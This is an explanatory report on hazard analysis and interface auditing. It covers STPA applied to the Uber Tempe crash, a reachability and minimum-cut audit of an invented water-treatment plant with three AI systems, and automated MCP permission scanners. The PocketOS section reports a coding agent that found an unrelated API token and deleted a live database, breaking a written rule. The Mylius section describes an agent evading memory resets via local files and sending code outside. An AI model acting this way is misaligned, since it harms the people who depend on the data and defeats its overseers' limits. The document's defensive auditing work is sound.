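1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and with what feedback.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning actions that would lead to a hazard in some particular situation.
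4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

For the Uber car, the loss is the death of a road user, and the hazard is that the car heads toward a person without slowing down enough. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the car must brake as hard as necessary when a person is in its path.

The control structure can be written out in words:

- Uber's management decides where the cars drive and how many operators each one carries. Its feedback includes video of the operators, which supervisors rarely reviewed.
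- The operator engages Uber's system and can take over by steering, braking or accelerating. Her feedback is her view of the road and any alerts.
- Uber's system controls the steering, throttle and brakes, and it can alert the operator. Engaging it switches off Volvo's system. Its feedback comes from its own sensors.
- Volvo's system can warn the driver and apply the brakes, using its own radar and camera for feedback.
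- The brake module receives braking commands from the operator and both automatic systems, and applies the brakes.

This structure already has two weak points. The brake module receives commands from three sources, and the operator gets no feedback when Uber's system begins its one-second delay.

### The four questions applied to the brakes

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks whether it would be hazardous if the controller

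- did not give it;
- gave it wrongly, for example when it was not needed;
- gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- stopped it too soon or applied it for too long.

The table below does this for the automatic control actions that affect the brakes. Some entries describe what happened in Tempe, and others describe hazards an analyst could have anticipated.

| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
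|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's system brakes | Does not brake hard when a collision is unavoidable | Brakes hard for a false alarm, and the car behind hits it | Waits one second before braking | Releases the brakes when the object's label changes |
| Volvo's system brakes | Does not brake for a pedestrian while Uber's system is driving | Brakes because it misreads a signal from Uber's radar | Brakes while Uber's system is sending a different command | Releases the brakes when the operator engages Uber's system |
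| Engaging Uber's system switches off Volvo's | Both systems send commands, and the brake module has no rule for choosing | Switches it off when nothing else can brake as hard | Switches it off before Uber's system is ready to brake | Keeps it off during an emergency |

The first entry for Volvo's system exposes the fault: the system does not brake for a pedestrian while Uber's system is driving. An analyst can write this entry without knowing that an off switch exists, because they only have to judge whether failing to brake would be dangerous. The fourth step is to find out how the system could fail to brake. Asking Volvo's or Uber's engineers would reveal the automatic switch-off, the radar interference and the lack of a priority rule.

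The third row identifies the same fault from the other side of the interface, but an analyst would include that row only after learning that engaging one system disables the other. The row's "not given" entry shows that simply leaving Volvo's system on would have created a different hazard.

This analysis benefits from hindsight, since anyone who knows how the crash happened will put the right boxes in the diagram and notice the right entry. In 2017, an analyst might have left Volvo's system out of the control structure on the plausible ground that it was never on during tests, and the table would then have had no row for it. To avoid this, an auditor should draw every controller that is physically present, even if it is switched off, just as Boeing's analysts drew every switch closed.

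Uber would also have had to act on the result. The two companies already knew that Volvo's braking was off, but the entry would have required someone to write down what replaced it, which was a single operator. Uber had used two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person.

### Two controllers and one set of brakes

The lack of a priority rule can be a problem whenever someone adds an AI system to a machine that already has automatic protection. If Uber's system commands gentle braking at the same moment as Volvo's commands an emergency stop, the brake module needs a rule for choosing between them, and each obvious rule has a drawback.

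If the module always follows Uber's system, a request for gentle braking cancels the emergency stop. That would recreate the Tempe fault even with both systems switched on. If the module follows whichever command arrived last, the braking depends on the timing of messages and may alternate between gentle and hard.

The module could instead follow whichever command is for harder braking. Suppose that each system misses one pedestrian in 100 and brakes needlessly once in 10,000 miles. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01), but the car will brake needlessly about twice in 10,000 miles. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because a dark coat on a dark road is hard for more than one kind of sensor to see. The extra stops also carry some risk. Uber's records show 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving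 test cars in the 18 months or so before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. (The records don't show how many of these followed unnecessary braking.)

Following the harder braking command is usually the better default for preventing collisions with pedestrians, because the learned system can then add braking but not reduce it. The auditor still needs to test this rule by sending both commands at once and recording what the brakes do, since testing each system on its own would never exercise it.

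Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed about nine months later, on 20 December 2018. By then, Uber and Volvo had solved the two problems that made their systems incompatible. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority, so Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on while Uber's system drove. The NTSB reports only that priority depends on the circumstances, which is too vague for an auditor to test.

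Uber also changed its own software. The system no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it would brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. It kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

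In a simulation that Uber ran with data from the crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its experience there is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

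### How many hazards STPA finds

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older techniques, such as fault trees, STPA found all the accident scenarios the older techniques did and many more. The additional scenarios often involved software, or had no component failure. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

The claim comes from the method's own developers, who refer readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops for details. The number of scenarios is also a poor measure on its own, because one analyst may list three where another lists a single broader one. Kim, in lecture slides on subsea engineering, says more cautiously that STPA can "theoretically" cover a wider range of causes than two older methods. The claim is plausible for the Uber car, where a search for broken components would have found none, but it would be unwise to rely on it to measure how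 many hazards remain.

Even if one analyst produces a long list of scenarios, another may produce a different one. The four questions should help, since they make everyone consider the same combinations. 向山 (2025), in a note for a Japanese embedded-systems association, argues that people who look for scenarios by studying the diagram freely may concentrate on a few viewpoints and leave large gaps. Filling in a template makes the work somewhat more objective and improves its coverage. 向山 also allows analysts to drop an entry that plainly cannot happen in practice, if they record why.

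But the template sets only the questions. Analysts who draw different control structures will fill in different tables, and their answers depend on what they know about the system. An auditor can get some idea of how much this matters by having two people draw the structure and complete the table separately. If only one of them lists a particular controller, someone should check whether it exists.

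### Using the method on newer AI systems

Some researchers have begun to apply STPA to language-model agents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyzes a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research. The agent can edit a code repository and browse the web, and might send the company's code to outsiders. The controllers include the agent, the software that routes its requests, other models that monitor it, and the staff who can shut it down.

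One safeguard in the scenario is to reset the agent's memory between tasks. The analysis shows that the agent could defeat this safeguard by storing information in local files before a reset and reading it afterwards. This could happen even if the reset works perfectly, because file access is an ordinary permission that the agent needs for its work. Another entry concerns staff who take too long to shut the agent down after it tries to send code out. A review limited to the model itself would not include that entry.

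Mylius worked from a description, so his example shows how to ask the questions, not how often real agents do these things. He also cites a pilot study of a working system at Google, in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Had Google known earlier about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The service was not an AI agent, but the study gives an idea of how much work STPA takes.

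STPA produces a list of safety requirements, such as "the car must brake for a pedestrian in any driving mode". Engineers then need other methods to show that the system, including any learned component, meets them. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this for software that learns by trial and error. The procedure assumes that the system's safety requirements are already correct. For its example of a small delivery vehicle, the paper uses HAZOP, an older hazard-analysis method, to help derive them. If Uber's engineers had followed such a procedure without a requirement about Volvo's brakes, they could have completed every stage for the perception system and still sent the car out with its emergency braking off.

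## An inventory of write paths in a water-treatment plant

The brake module in Uber's test car took commands from three sources, few enough for an engineer to list from memory. A water-treatment plant can have hundreds of connected devices, and a route to its chemical pumps may run through office software that nobody thinks of as part of the plant. An auditor there needs a written inventory of write paths, compiled by a method that doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

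### What governments ask of operators

The joint guidance of December 2025 on AI in operational technology came from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), they ask operators to

- take an inventory of AI components and of other components that rely on them, and log the inputs and outputs of both;
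- log each AI system under an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts;
- push data out of the plant for the AI system to use, so that the AI system has no standing access into the plant's network;
- limit AI control of equipment without a person in the loop;
- require vendors to disclose what AI their products contain.

The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because the models can produce plausible but false information.

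The guidance is voluntary. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition wants CISA to issue a binding directive on operational technology. The directive would cover only equipment that US federal agencies own, so a town's water works would not have to follow it.

The guidance also has no procedure for the inventory. It doesn't explain how to find the components that rely on an AI system, or how many steps away from that system to look.

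An earlier guide, CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), sets out a procedure for making an inventory of equipment. It names 14 high-priority facts to record about each device, such as its manufacturer, network address and user accounts. The list does not include what the device can change in another device. The guide also states that it does not address safety topics such as risks to human life.

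In its worked example for the water sector, CISA rates emergency shutdown and chemical dosing systems as highly critical and operator workstations as low in criticality. CISA developed the example in online sessions without a real site to inspect, so it stopped before mapping the communication pathways. Someone who relied on these ratings would look least closely at the workstations, even if one of them could send commands to the shutdown system. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, a 2025 guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, recommends combining a device's own criticality with information about what it connects to.

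### Zones and conduits

The usual way to organise those connections is with the zones and conduits of ISA/IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. A zone is a group of assets with the same security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication assets that carries only authorised traffic between zones. In a water works, the controllers might form one zone and the office computers another, with a firewall in the conduit between them.

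Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following these standards should face little risk from AI embedded in its products. The conduits allow only communication that someone has explicitly approved, so they would block an embedded model from connecting to the internet.

This argument is good for connections that nobody approved, but weaker for an AI system that the plant has connected on purpose, because the system's commands are among the approved traffic. A firewall that allows dose settings will usually allow wrong ones too. Zones also do little about writes between devices in the same zone. Staff normally approve conduits one at a time, so they may never see that three harmless-looking approvals together form a path from an office program to a safety controller.

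Stricter identity checks do not solve this problem. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes newer guidance from the US National Security Agency that recommends continuously verifying users, devices and communications. An AI system that sends a harmful command from its own account would pass such a check, because the command does come from that account.

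Many plants have not divided their networks into zones. Greig reports the coalition's account of recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, in which many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, should never have been on the internet, and were not separated from the rest of the network. In such a plant, an auditor should assume that every device can write to every other until there is evidence that it can't.

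### What a bill of materials leaves out

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a piece of software. In the December guidance, CISA recommends requesting one from vendors to help find out how they have embedded AI in their products. If the SBOM for a pump controller includes a machine-learning library, the auditor knows to ask which model the controller runs.

But the guidance says the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for any other software, so a vendor can meet the minimum without describing the model. The guidance refers readers to a paper by a G7 working group for additional elements that an SBOM for AI might include.

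A more basic limitation for the inventory is that an SBOM lists what a product contains, but not what it can change. Two plants could install the same product, with the same SBOM, and one might give it read-only access while the other gives it an administrator's login. An SBOM may also omit the AI if the product sends its data to a model on the vendor's servers.

CISA therefore suggests also asking vendors where they host their models and whether the product can work without a continuous connection to those models. It advises operators to agree with the vendor on when they can switch AI features off, and it wants vendors to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These answers are useful, but the vendor of a scheduling program won't know that a customer's own script copies the program's output into the control system.

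### An invented plant with three AI systems

This example uses an invented plant that disinfects drinking water with chlorine. The plant has two programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and drive valves, pumps and motors. The dosing PLC, D, runs the chlorine pump. The safety PLC, P, performs one safety function, stopping the pump when the treated water contains too much chlorine.

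Operators watch and command the plant through a SCADA server, S. (SCADA stands for supervisory control and data acquisition.) The plant also has three AI systems:

- F, a dose forecaster, predicts how much chlorine the water will need and writes a dose setting to S.
- L, a maintenance assistant built on a language model, opens and closes work orders in the maintenance system, M.
- C, a coding assistant, writes control logic into a repository, R. Engineers load this logic into the PLCs from an engineering workstation, W.

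In graph theory, the arrows in a drawing of components and interfaces are called edges, and this plant has nine:

| Edge | What the first component can change in the second |
|---|---|
| F → S | The dose setting, and any other value on S, because nobody restricted F's account |
| L → M | Work orders, including which instruments are under repair |
| M → S | The list of instruments that S treats as out of service |
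| C → R | The stored control logic |
| R → W | The logic that W will load |
| S → D | The dose setting in use |
| S → P | A bypass that makes P ignore an instrument under repair |
| W → D | D's program |
| W → P | P's program, including the chlorine level at which it stops the pump |

The same plant as a diagram:

```
F ------------> S ----> D and P
L ----> M ----> S
C ----> R ----> W ----> D and P
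```

No AI system writes to P directly. The plant has three AI accounts, one each on the SCADA server, the maintenance system and the repository. If the plant's manager checked them, she might reasonably conclude that AI could not affect the chlorine shutdown.

But suppose a technician writes that the chlorine analyser "needs looking at". L opens a work order, and M adds the analyser to the instruments under repair. S then sends P the bypass, which is meant to keep P from stopping the pump while someone cleans the analyser. Although nobody has started cleaning it, P is now ignoring the only instrument that could make it stop the pump. Every program did what its designers intended, but together they gave L inhibiting write access to P through three steps.

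### Tracing backwards from the safety PLC

One component can reach another if a chain of edges leads from the first to the second. To find everything that can reach P, the auditor starts with P alone, adds every component that writes to it, then adds every component that writes to those, and stops when a round adds nothing new. If B(k) is the set after k rounds, the rule is:

B(0) = {P}

B(k+1) = B(k) together with every component that has an edge into B(k)

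For the invented plant this gives:

| Round | Components added | Edges responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, W | S → P, W → P |
| 2 | F, M, R | F → S, M → S, R → W |
| 3 | L, C | L → M, C → R |
| 4 | None | |

All three AI systems are in the final set, so they can all reach P. The only component outside the set is D, which does not write to anything.

The number of rounds matters because an operator might read "other components reliant on the AI" in the December guidance as meaning only those that receive the AI's output directly. The operator would then list S, M and R but omit the safety PLC.

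This search is quick even for a large plant, because it checks each edge only once and doesn't list the separate paths. A plant with 1,000 components and 5,000 edges needs about 5,000 checks, which a computer can do almost instantly. The hard part is finding out which edges exist.

The result is conservative, because an edge into S and an edge out of S don't prove that a change arriving by the first can leave by the second. If engineers restricted F's account to the dose setting, the auditor could replace S with two points, one for the dose setting and one for the bypass. F would then reach D but not P, while L could still reach P through the bypass. The auditor should split S this way only after logging in with F's account and recording that S rejects any other change.

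### Finding the smallest cut

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from any AI system to P. A minimum cut is one with the fewest edges. (If some edges are harder to remove than others, engineers can give each one a cost and look for the cut with the lowest total.)

The auditor first checks whether removing one edge could be enough. The paths F → S → P and C → R → W → P share no edges, so removing any single edge leaves at least one of them intact. A cut therefore needs at least two edges.

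Only two edges, S → P and W → P, lead into P. Removing both closes every path to P, including L's, so the minimum cut has exactly two edges.

The max-flow min-cut theorem guarantees that this kind of argument always exists. In any such graph, the smallest number of edges in a cut equals the largest number of paths that share no edge. For a big plant, software can find both the cut and the paths, and the auditor can then check them by hand. The paths prove that no smaller cut exists, and a new reachability search proves that the cut works.

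The nine edges form 36 pairs, three of which are cuts. The other two cuts combine S → P with either C → R or R → W. Removing C → R means giving up the coding assistant, and removing R → W means engineers can't load anyone's logic from the repository, even into D.

Cutting W → P also protects P from AI tools installed on the workstation later. The other two options leave the workstation connected to the safety PLC, so any such tool would have a path to P. With S → P and W → P gone, AI systems that the auditor has overlooked elsewhere have no path to P unless there is an unknown edge into P itself.

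### What it takes to remove an edge

Removing S → P stops operators from bypassing an instrument from the control room. The plant could instead put a key switch on P's cabinet, which somebody would have to walk over and turn. P can still send its readings to S through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction. NCSC notes that such fixed hardware is harder to change than a one-way flow that relies on network settings.

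To remove W → P, engineers could program P from a laptop that never joins the network. But if they use a memory stick to copy logic from R to the laptop, C has a new path to P through the stick. P's logic therefore needs a separate store that C cannot write to. An engineer could still paste in a few lines that C wrote, so AI-written code also needs its own checks before anyone loads it onto P.

The auditor then tests both changes by trying to send P a bypass from S and a new program from W, and records that P accepts neither.

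All three AI systems can still reach D after the two cuts. Separating them from both PLCs would take at least three cuts, such as F → S, L → M and C → R. But the plant bought F to set doses, so it will presumably want to keep F's path to D and limit what can pass along it. For example, D could reject any dose outside a fixed range. But that range would be in D's program, which C can reach through the repository and the workstation. The final limit on chlorine therefore belongs in P, which no AI system can reach once the two cuts are in place.

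### Applying the December guidance to the plant

The graph makes it easier to judge how much the guidance would help. Pushing data out of the plant works well for an AI system that only produces a report. The guidance's example is a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and has read-only access to plant data. But F's answer has to come back into the plant. F could run outside the plant and leave each dose setting in a holding file for S to collect. This would be an improvement, because F would have no standing access and S could check the number before using it. But the edge F → S would remain, since F could still change the dose.

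Logging under a distinct identity helps with F as well, but it would not have revealed L's part in the bypass. M sends its list of instruments from its own account, so the log on S would show M as the source. To fix this, M would have to pass on the name of whoever opened the work order. Otherwise, investigators would have to match entries in two logs by time, which is slow and may be ambiguous if several people opened work orders that morning.

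The advice against using language models for safety decisions is sound, and the plant's manager would probably say that she follows it because she uses L for paperwork. Whether that paperwork amounts to a safety decision depends on the edges M → S and S → P, and whoever bought L may not have known about either edge.

The inventory also has to include cases where an AI system stops sending anything. If F goes offline, S might keep using the last dose setting for days while the river gets dirtier. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes a 2026 initiative in which CISA asks operators to prepare to run isolated from outside networks for weeks or months. When rehearsing this, operators could disconnect F under supervision and record what changes to find out what relies on it.

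### Where the edges come from

The nine edges were given for the invented plant, but an auditor at a real plant has to assemble the list from several sources, each of them incomplete. NCSC recommends drawing on staff, documents, configurations and scans.

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files, such as firewall rules and PLC projects | Connections that the plant permits, including ones it rarely uses | Equipment that nobody documented, and changes since someone saved the file |
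| Accounts and permissions | What each AI system could change if it tried | Changes that another program passes on under its own account, as M does |
| Network captures, which record traffic without adding any | Connections in actual use, whether or not anyone approved them | Rare events, memory sticks, and links that bypass the recording point |
| Interviews | Workarounds, manual copying and the reasons for odd connections | Whatever staff have forgotten, never knew or would rather not mention |
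| Vendor disclosures | Built-in AI, remote access and hosted models | What the plant itself connected to the product after buying it |

Food Engineering quotes Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controls, as saying that security teams need more than a list of network addresses. They also need the software versions, user accounts, privilege levels and configuration of every device. For write paths, privilege levels matter most because they determine whether a program can change a value or only read it.

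Network captures are the most persuasive source because they show what the plant actually does, but they record only what happens while they are running. If engineers load new logic into P every 90 days, a two-week capture has roughly a 16% chance of including a load (14 ÷ 90). An auditor who relied on the capture would probably leave out W → P, one of the two edges that matter most.

Active scanning, in which a program sends queries to each device and studies the replies, can fill some gaps. NCSC warns that scanning may overwhelm older controllers and make them freeze or crash. NCSC advises using only methods that the equipment's manufacturer has tested, and scheduling scans for maintenance periods. The risk of a freeze or crash is a strong reason not to scan a safety PLC while the plant relies on it for protection.

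Some connections never cross the plant's own network. NCSC gives the example of a 4G modem inside a vendor's equipment, which gives the vendor unrestricted remote access and which the operator may not know about. An auditor might find the modem by checking a hardware bill of materials or opening the cabinet.

Interviews are the best chance of finding unapproved AI tools. According to Food Engineering, 20% of respondents in a 2025 IBM study said they had suffered a data breach involving such tools. The figure covers data breaches at businesses in general, so it is only loosely relevant to a water works. But an engineer who pastes P's logic into a public chatbot, then pastes the improved version back, has created an edge that no network capture would identify as a write to P. People are more likely to mention this if the auditor asks what they find useful than if the question sounds accusatory.

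Servers that many devices share deserve separate review. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (October 2026) describes a laboratory test plant at the consultancy Booz Allen in which a single SCADA gateway held live sessions with fourteen devices.

### Cross-checking the sources

The auditor records dated evidence for each edge, then looks for disagreements between sources. A connection that appears in the firewall rules but never in a capture may be unused, but it stays in the inventory until someone removes the permission. A connection that appears in a capture but not in any document needs an explanation, and NCSC advises finding out whether the change was planned before adding it to the record.

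The overlap between two sources also gives a rough estimate of how many edges are missing from both. Suppose the configuration files for a larger plant show 40 edges and captures show 30, with 24 in both. The captures therefore include 24 of the 40 edges in the files, or 60%. If they include the same share of all edges, the plant has about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6). The two sources together list 46, so about four are missing.

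This method, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, assumes that each source misses edges independently of the other. That is unlikely here, because a modem inside a vendor's cabinet would probably appear in neither source. The true number missing is therefore likely to be more than four. The estimate is still useful as a warning, because if two sources hardly overlap, the inventory is far from complete.

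A cut can fail to block every path if the drawing is missing an edge. Suppose the auditor left the chlorine analyser out of the first drawing because it seemed only to send readings. In an interview, a technician mentions that he recalibrates it from the control room, so the auditor adds edges from S to the analyser and from the analyser to P. The new drawing shows that every AI system that can reach S has a path to P that avoids both cuts. If a bad calibration makes the analyser read low, P will keep the pump running while the chlorine rises, even though P has no fault and nobody has changed its program.

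The minimum cut now has three edges, and the auditor would add the one from S to the analyser. To catch this kind of path early, the auditor should list everything P reads and ask who or what can change each item.

### Changes that reopen the inventory

An inventory is accurate only until somebody changes the plant. In its guide to equipment inventories, CISA wants operators to update the record whenever they add or remove a device, even under emergency authority. For write paths that isn't enough, because a new edge can appear without a new device. The auditor should reopen the inventory when

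- an AI system gets a new account, permission or software tool;
- a vendor's update adds an AI feature or a remote connection;
- someone changes a firewall rule, even temporarily;
- a conventional program starts passing on data that it used to keep;
- the safety PLC gets a new input or a new function;
- a capture shows traffic that the inventory does not explain.

The fourth item is easy to miss. L might have worked safely with M for a year before an engineer set M to send its repair list to S, to save the operators some typing. That change would not have involved modifying an AI system, so it would not have triggered a review that covered only changes to AI.

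Vendors' updates are also hard to keep track of. Food Engineering reports that Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions is adding an AI assistant to GENESIS, its software for building SCADA displays. The assistant will generate graphic symbols with built-in alarm levels and actions, so the symbols are not necessarily harmless. Roy Kok, the product marketing manager, expects that AI assistants could build whole applications from prompts, and that systems might eventually detect new equipment and configure themselves. In a plant with such a system, new write paths could appear without a person creating them.

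Retraining a model does not by itself change the graph. The auditor has already assumed that F might send any value its interface can carry, and a retrained F can't do worse than that. A new version of L that can also send messages to S does change the graph, because it adds an edge.

Most changes need only a quick check. The auditor keeps one list of everything an AI system can reach and another of everything that can reach P. A single new edge creates a path from an AI system to P only if it starts at an AI system or a component on the first list and ends at P or a component on the second. After the two cuts in the nine-edge plant, the first list contains S, M, R, W and D, and the second is empty, so the new edge would have to end at P itself. Connecting M to D therefore gives no AI system a path to P, but letting D signal P to ignore its readings while the pump is being flushed gives all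 three AI systems one.

The check depends on someone reporting the change. Agents' tool permissions may change too often for a person to track, so they are worth scanning automatically. For the rest of the plant, repeating the network capture at intervals will reveal some unreported changes. The capture should include at least one period when engineers are loading new logic, because W → P would be in use then.

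## Finding what an agent can change: the PocketOS deletion and automated permission audits

In the invented water-treatment plant, each AI system wrote only through the account the plant had given it. An agent that can read files and run commands may also find someone else's credential and use it. In April 2026, a coding agent did this at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, and deleted the company's live database.

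The business software involved performed no safety function. The incident matters for an interface audit because the agent got its write access from a credential, which no list of its tools would have shown. Engineers at a chemical plant could just as easily leave a controller's password in a file.

### The deletion on 24 April 2026

The fullest account is by the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. According to Crane, events went as follows:

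1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match, and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
2. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a key to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single delete command.
4. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.

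The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database that customers used. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes.

On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway had recovered the data by Sunday 26 April. (Leib implies that the deletion happened on the Saturday, but Crane and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both put it on the Friday.)

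### What Crane and Railway dispute

Railway gave its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by an employee, Abdelwahab. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that one command deleted the volume. He and Crane disagree about the token and the backups.

Crane writes that "every token is effectively root", meaning it gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token could cover just one environment. The token in this case covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

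Both could be largely right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, but he doesn't describe one that can only change domains. (Railway's sign-in scheme for third-party apps does have finer permissions.) A token restricted to staging should not have been able to delete a production volume, but it might still have been able to delete anything in staging.

Crane wrote that the command had erased the backups along with the volume. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate copies offsite and that the command only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes as apparently complete, supports Railway's account. But Crane says that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

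Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent found the token. An auditor who asked PocketOS which permissions it had granted the agent would probably not have heard about this token.

Both accounts come from companies with a stake in the matter, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. As Live Science cautions, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Railway's record of the request would be better evidence of what the agent did.

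The confession quotes a written instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asks for them. Crane says the wording is consistent with Cursor's documentation and his own project's rules. He concludes that enforcement has to be in the service that receives the command, which is also where an auditor would look for a limit.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already did. This is a good safeguard for data, but it limits only one of the token's powers. It would also transfer poorly to physical equipment, since nobody can undo an overdose of chlorine after people have drunk the water.

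### Credentials as hidden write paths

For an agent that can run any command, the auditor has to add up two kinds of access. If T is everything the agent's listed tools are meant to change, and A(k) is everything that credential k allows its holder to change, then the agent's write access W is

W = T ∪ A(k₁) ∪ A(k₂) ∪ …

with one term for every credential the agent can read and use. At PocketOS, T might have been little more than the project's files. A single token added the company's entire Railway account.

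The sum can grow, because a credential may give the agent access to a server that holds more credentials. The reachability search from the water-treatment plant example accounts for this if the auditor adds an edge for each credential, including those found on such servers.

A credential creates a write path only if the agent can read it, the agent can contact the service over the network, and the service accepts the credential. Removing any one of these conditions closes the path. Suppose an engineer at the invented plant saved the safety PLC's programming password in the repository, R. The coding assistant, C, can read R, so if it can also contact the safety PLC over the network, it has a direct route to the PLC's program. Restricting the engineering workstation would not help, because the route doesn't pass through it.

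### How agents discover and call tools

Most of the automated audits that researchers published in 2026 deal with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and within 16 months there were nearly 60,000 MCP servers, according to *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026).

The protocol has three roles. The host is the application that a person uses, such as a coding tool. The client is the part of the host that handles the protocol. The server is a separate program that offers tools, and it may run on the same computer or elsewhere. A typical exchange has four steps:

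1. The client asks the server for its tools, with a request called tools/list.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it accepts.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends these in a tools/call request. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which usually goes back to the model.

An auditor can also send the tools/list request and get the same list as the agent. This is a quick way to start an inventory, but it would have missed the interface used in the PocketOS deletion. Railway runs an MCP server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with it. The PocketOS agent instead sent its command directly to Railway's older interface, so a permission gateway that checked only MCP calls would not have stopped it.

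An auditor therefore needs to look in four places:

- **Tool descriptions**, for what each tool is supposed to do.
- **Source code**, for what the tool does when an agent calls it.
- **Configuration**, for which servers the host starts, which folders they can open and which accounts they use.
- **Credentials**, for every key, token and password that the agent or its servers can read, and what each one allows.

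### Three scanners and their test results

Three papers from 2026 describe programs that automate parts of this search. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, by Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, presents mcp-sec-audit, which looks for risky capabilities in MCP servers. *AGENT AUDIT*, by Zhang, Nian and Zhao, presents a scanner of the same name for an agent's code, configuration and stored credentials. Hou and colleagues present MCP-BiFlow, which follows data through a server's code.

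| Scanner | Test set | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-sec-audit, reading descriptions | 491 samples from a benchmark of tool-poisoning attacks | 367 samples | Not measured |
| mcp-sec-audit, reading code | 9 deliberately vulnerable servers | 2 servers | Not measured |
| mcp-sec-audit, running the servers | The same 9 servers | 9 servers | Not measured |
| Agent Audit | 22 samples containing 42 flaws | 40 flaws | 6 |
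| MCP-BiFlow | 32 publicly known vulnerabilities | 30 vulnerabilities | Not measurable, as every case was a real flaw |
| MCP-BiFlow | 15,452 public code repositories | 118 confirmed flaws | 431 of 549 candidates rejected |

The rows are not a ranking, because the test sets differ and each scanner counts something different.

### Matching words and running the server

The simpler half of mcp-sec-audit searches text for the words and patterns its rulebook lists for each capability. For example, a Python command that starts another program counts as command execution, and one that opens a file for writing counts as file writing. The scanner weights the matches and adds them up into a risk score out of 100.

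On the attack benchmark, this search flagged about three-quarters of the samples. Huang and colleagues also report a 100% detection rate for samples with explicit signs of a capability. That figure is nearly true by definition, since the rules search for those signs.

The scanner's risk scores are a bigger problem than its misses. It rated 92.3% of the results as low risk and the rest as medium. Huang and colleagues suggest using it to block new code automatically when it rates the risk as critical, but that setting would have blocked none of these attacks.

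The other half of mcp-sec-audit runs the server inside a container, an isolated environment on the test machine. One program calls the server's tools with hostile inputs, such as a file path that points outside the permitted folder. Another records, from the operating system's kernel, which programs the server starts, files it opens and connections it makes. This works for servers written in any programming language, whereas the text search missed all seven written in JavaScript.

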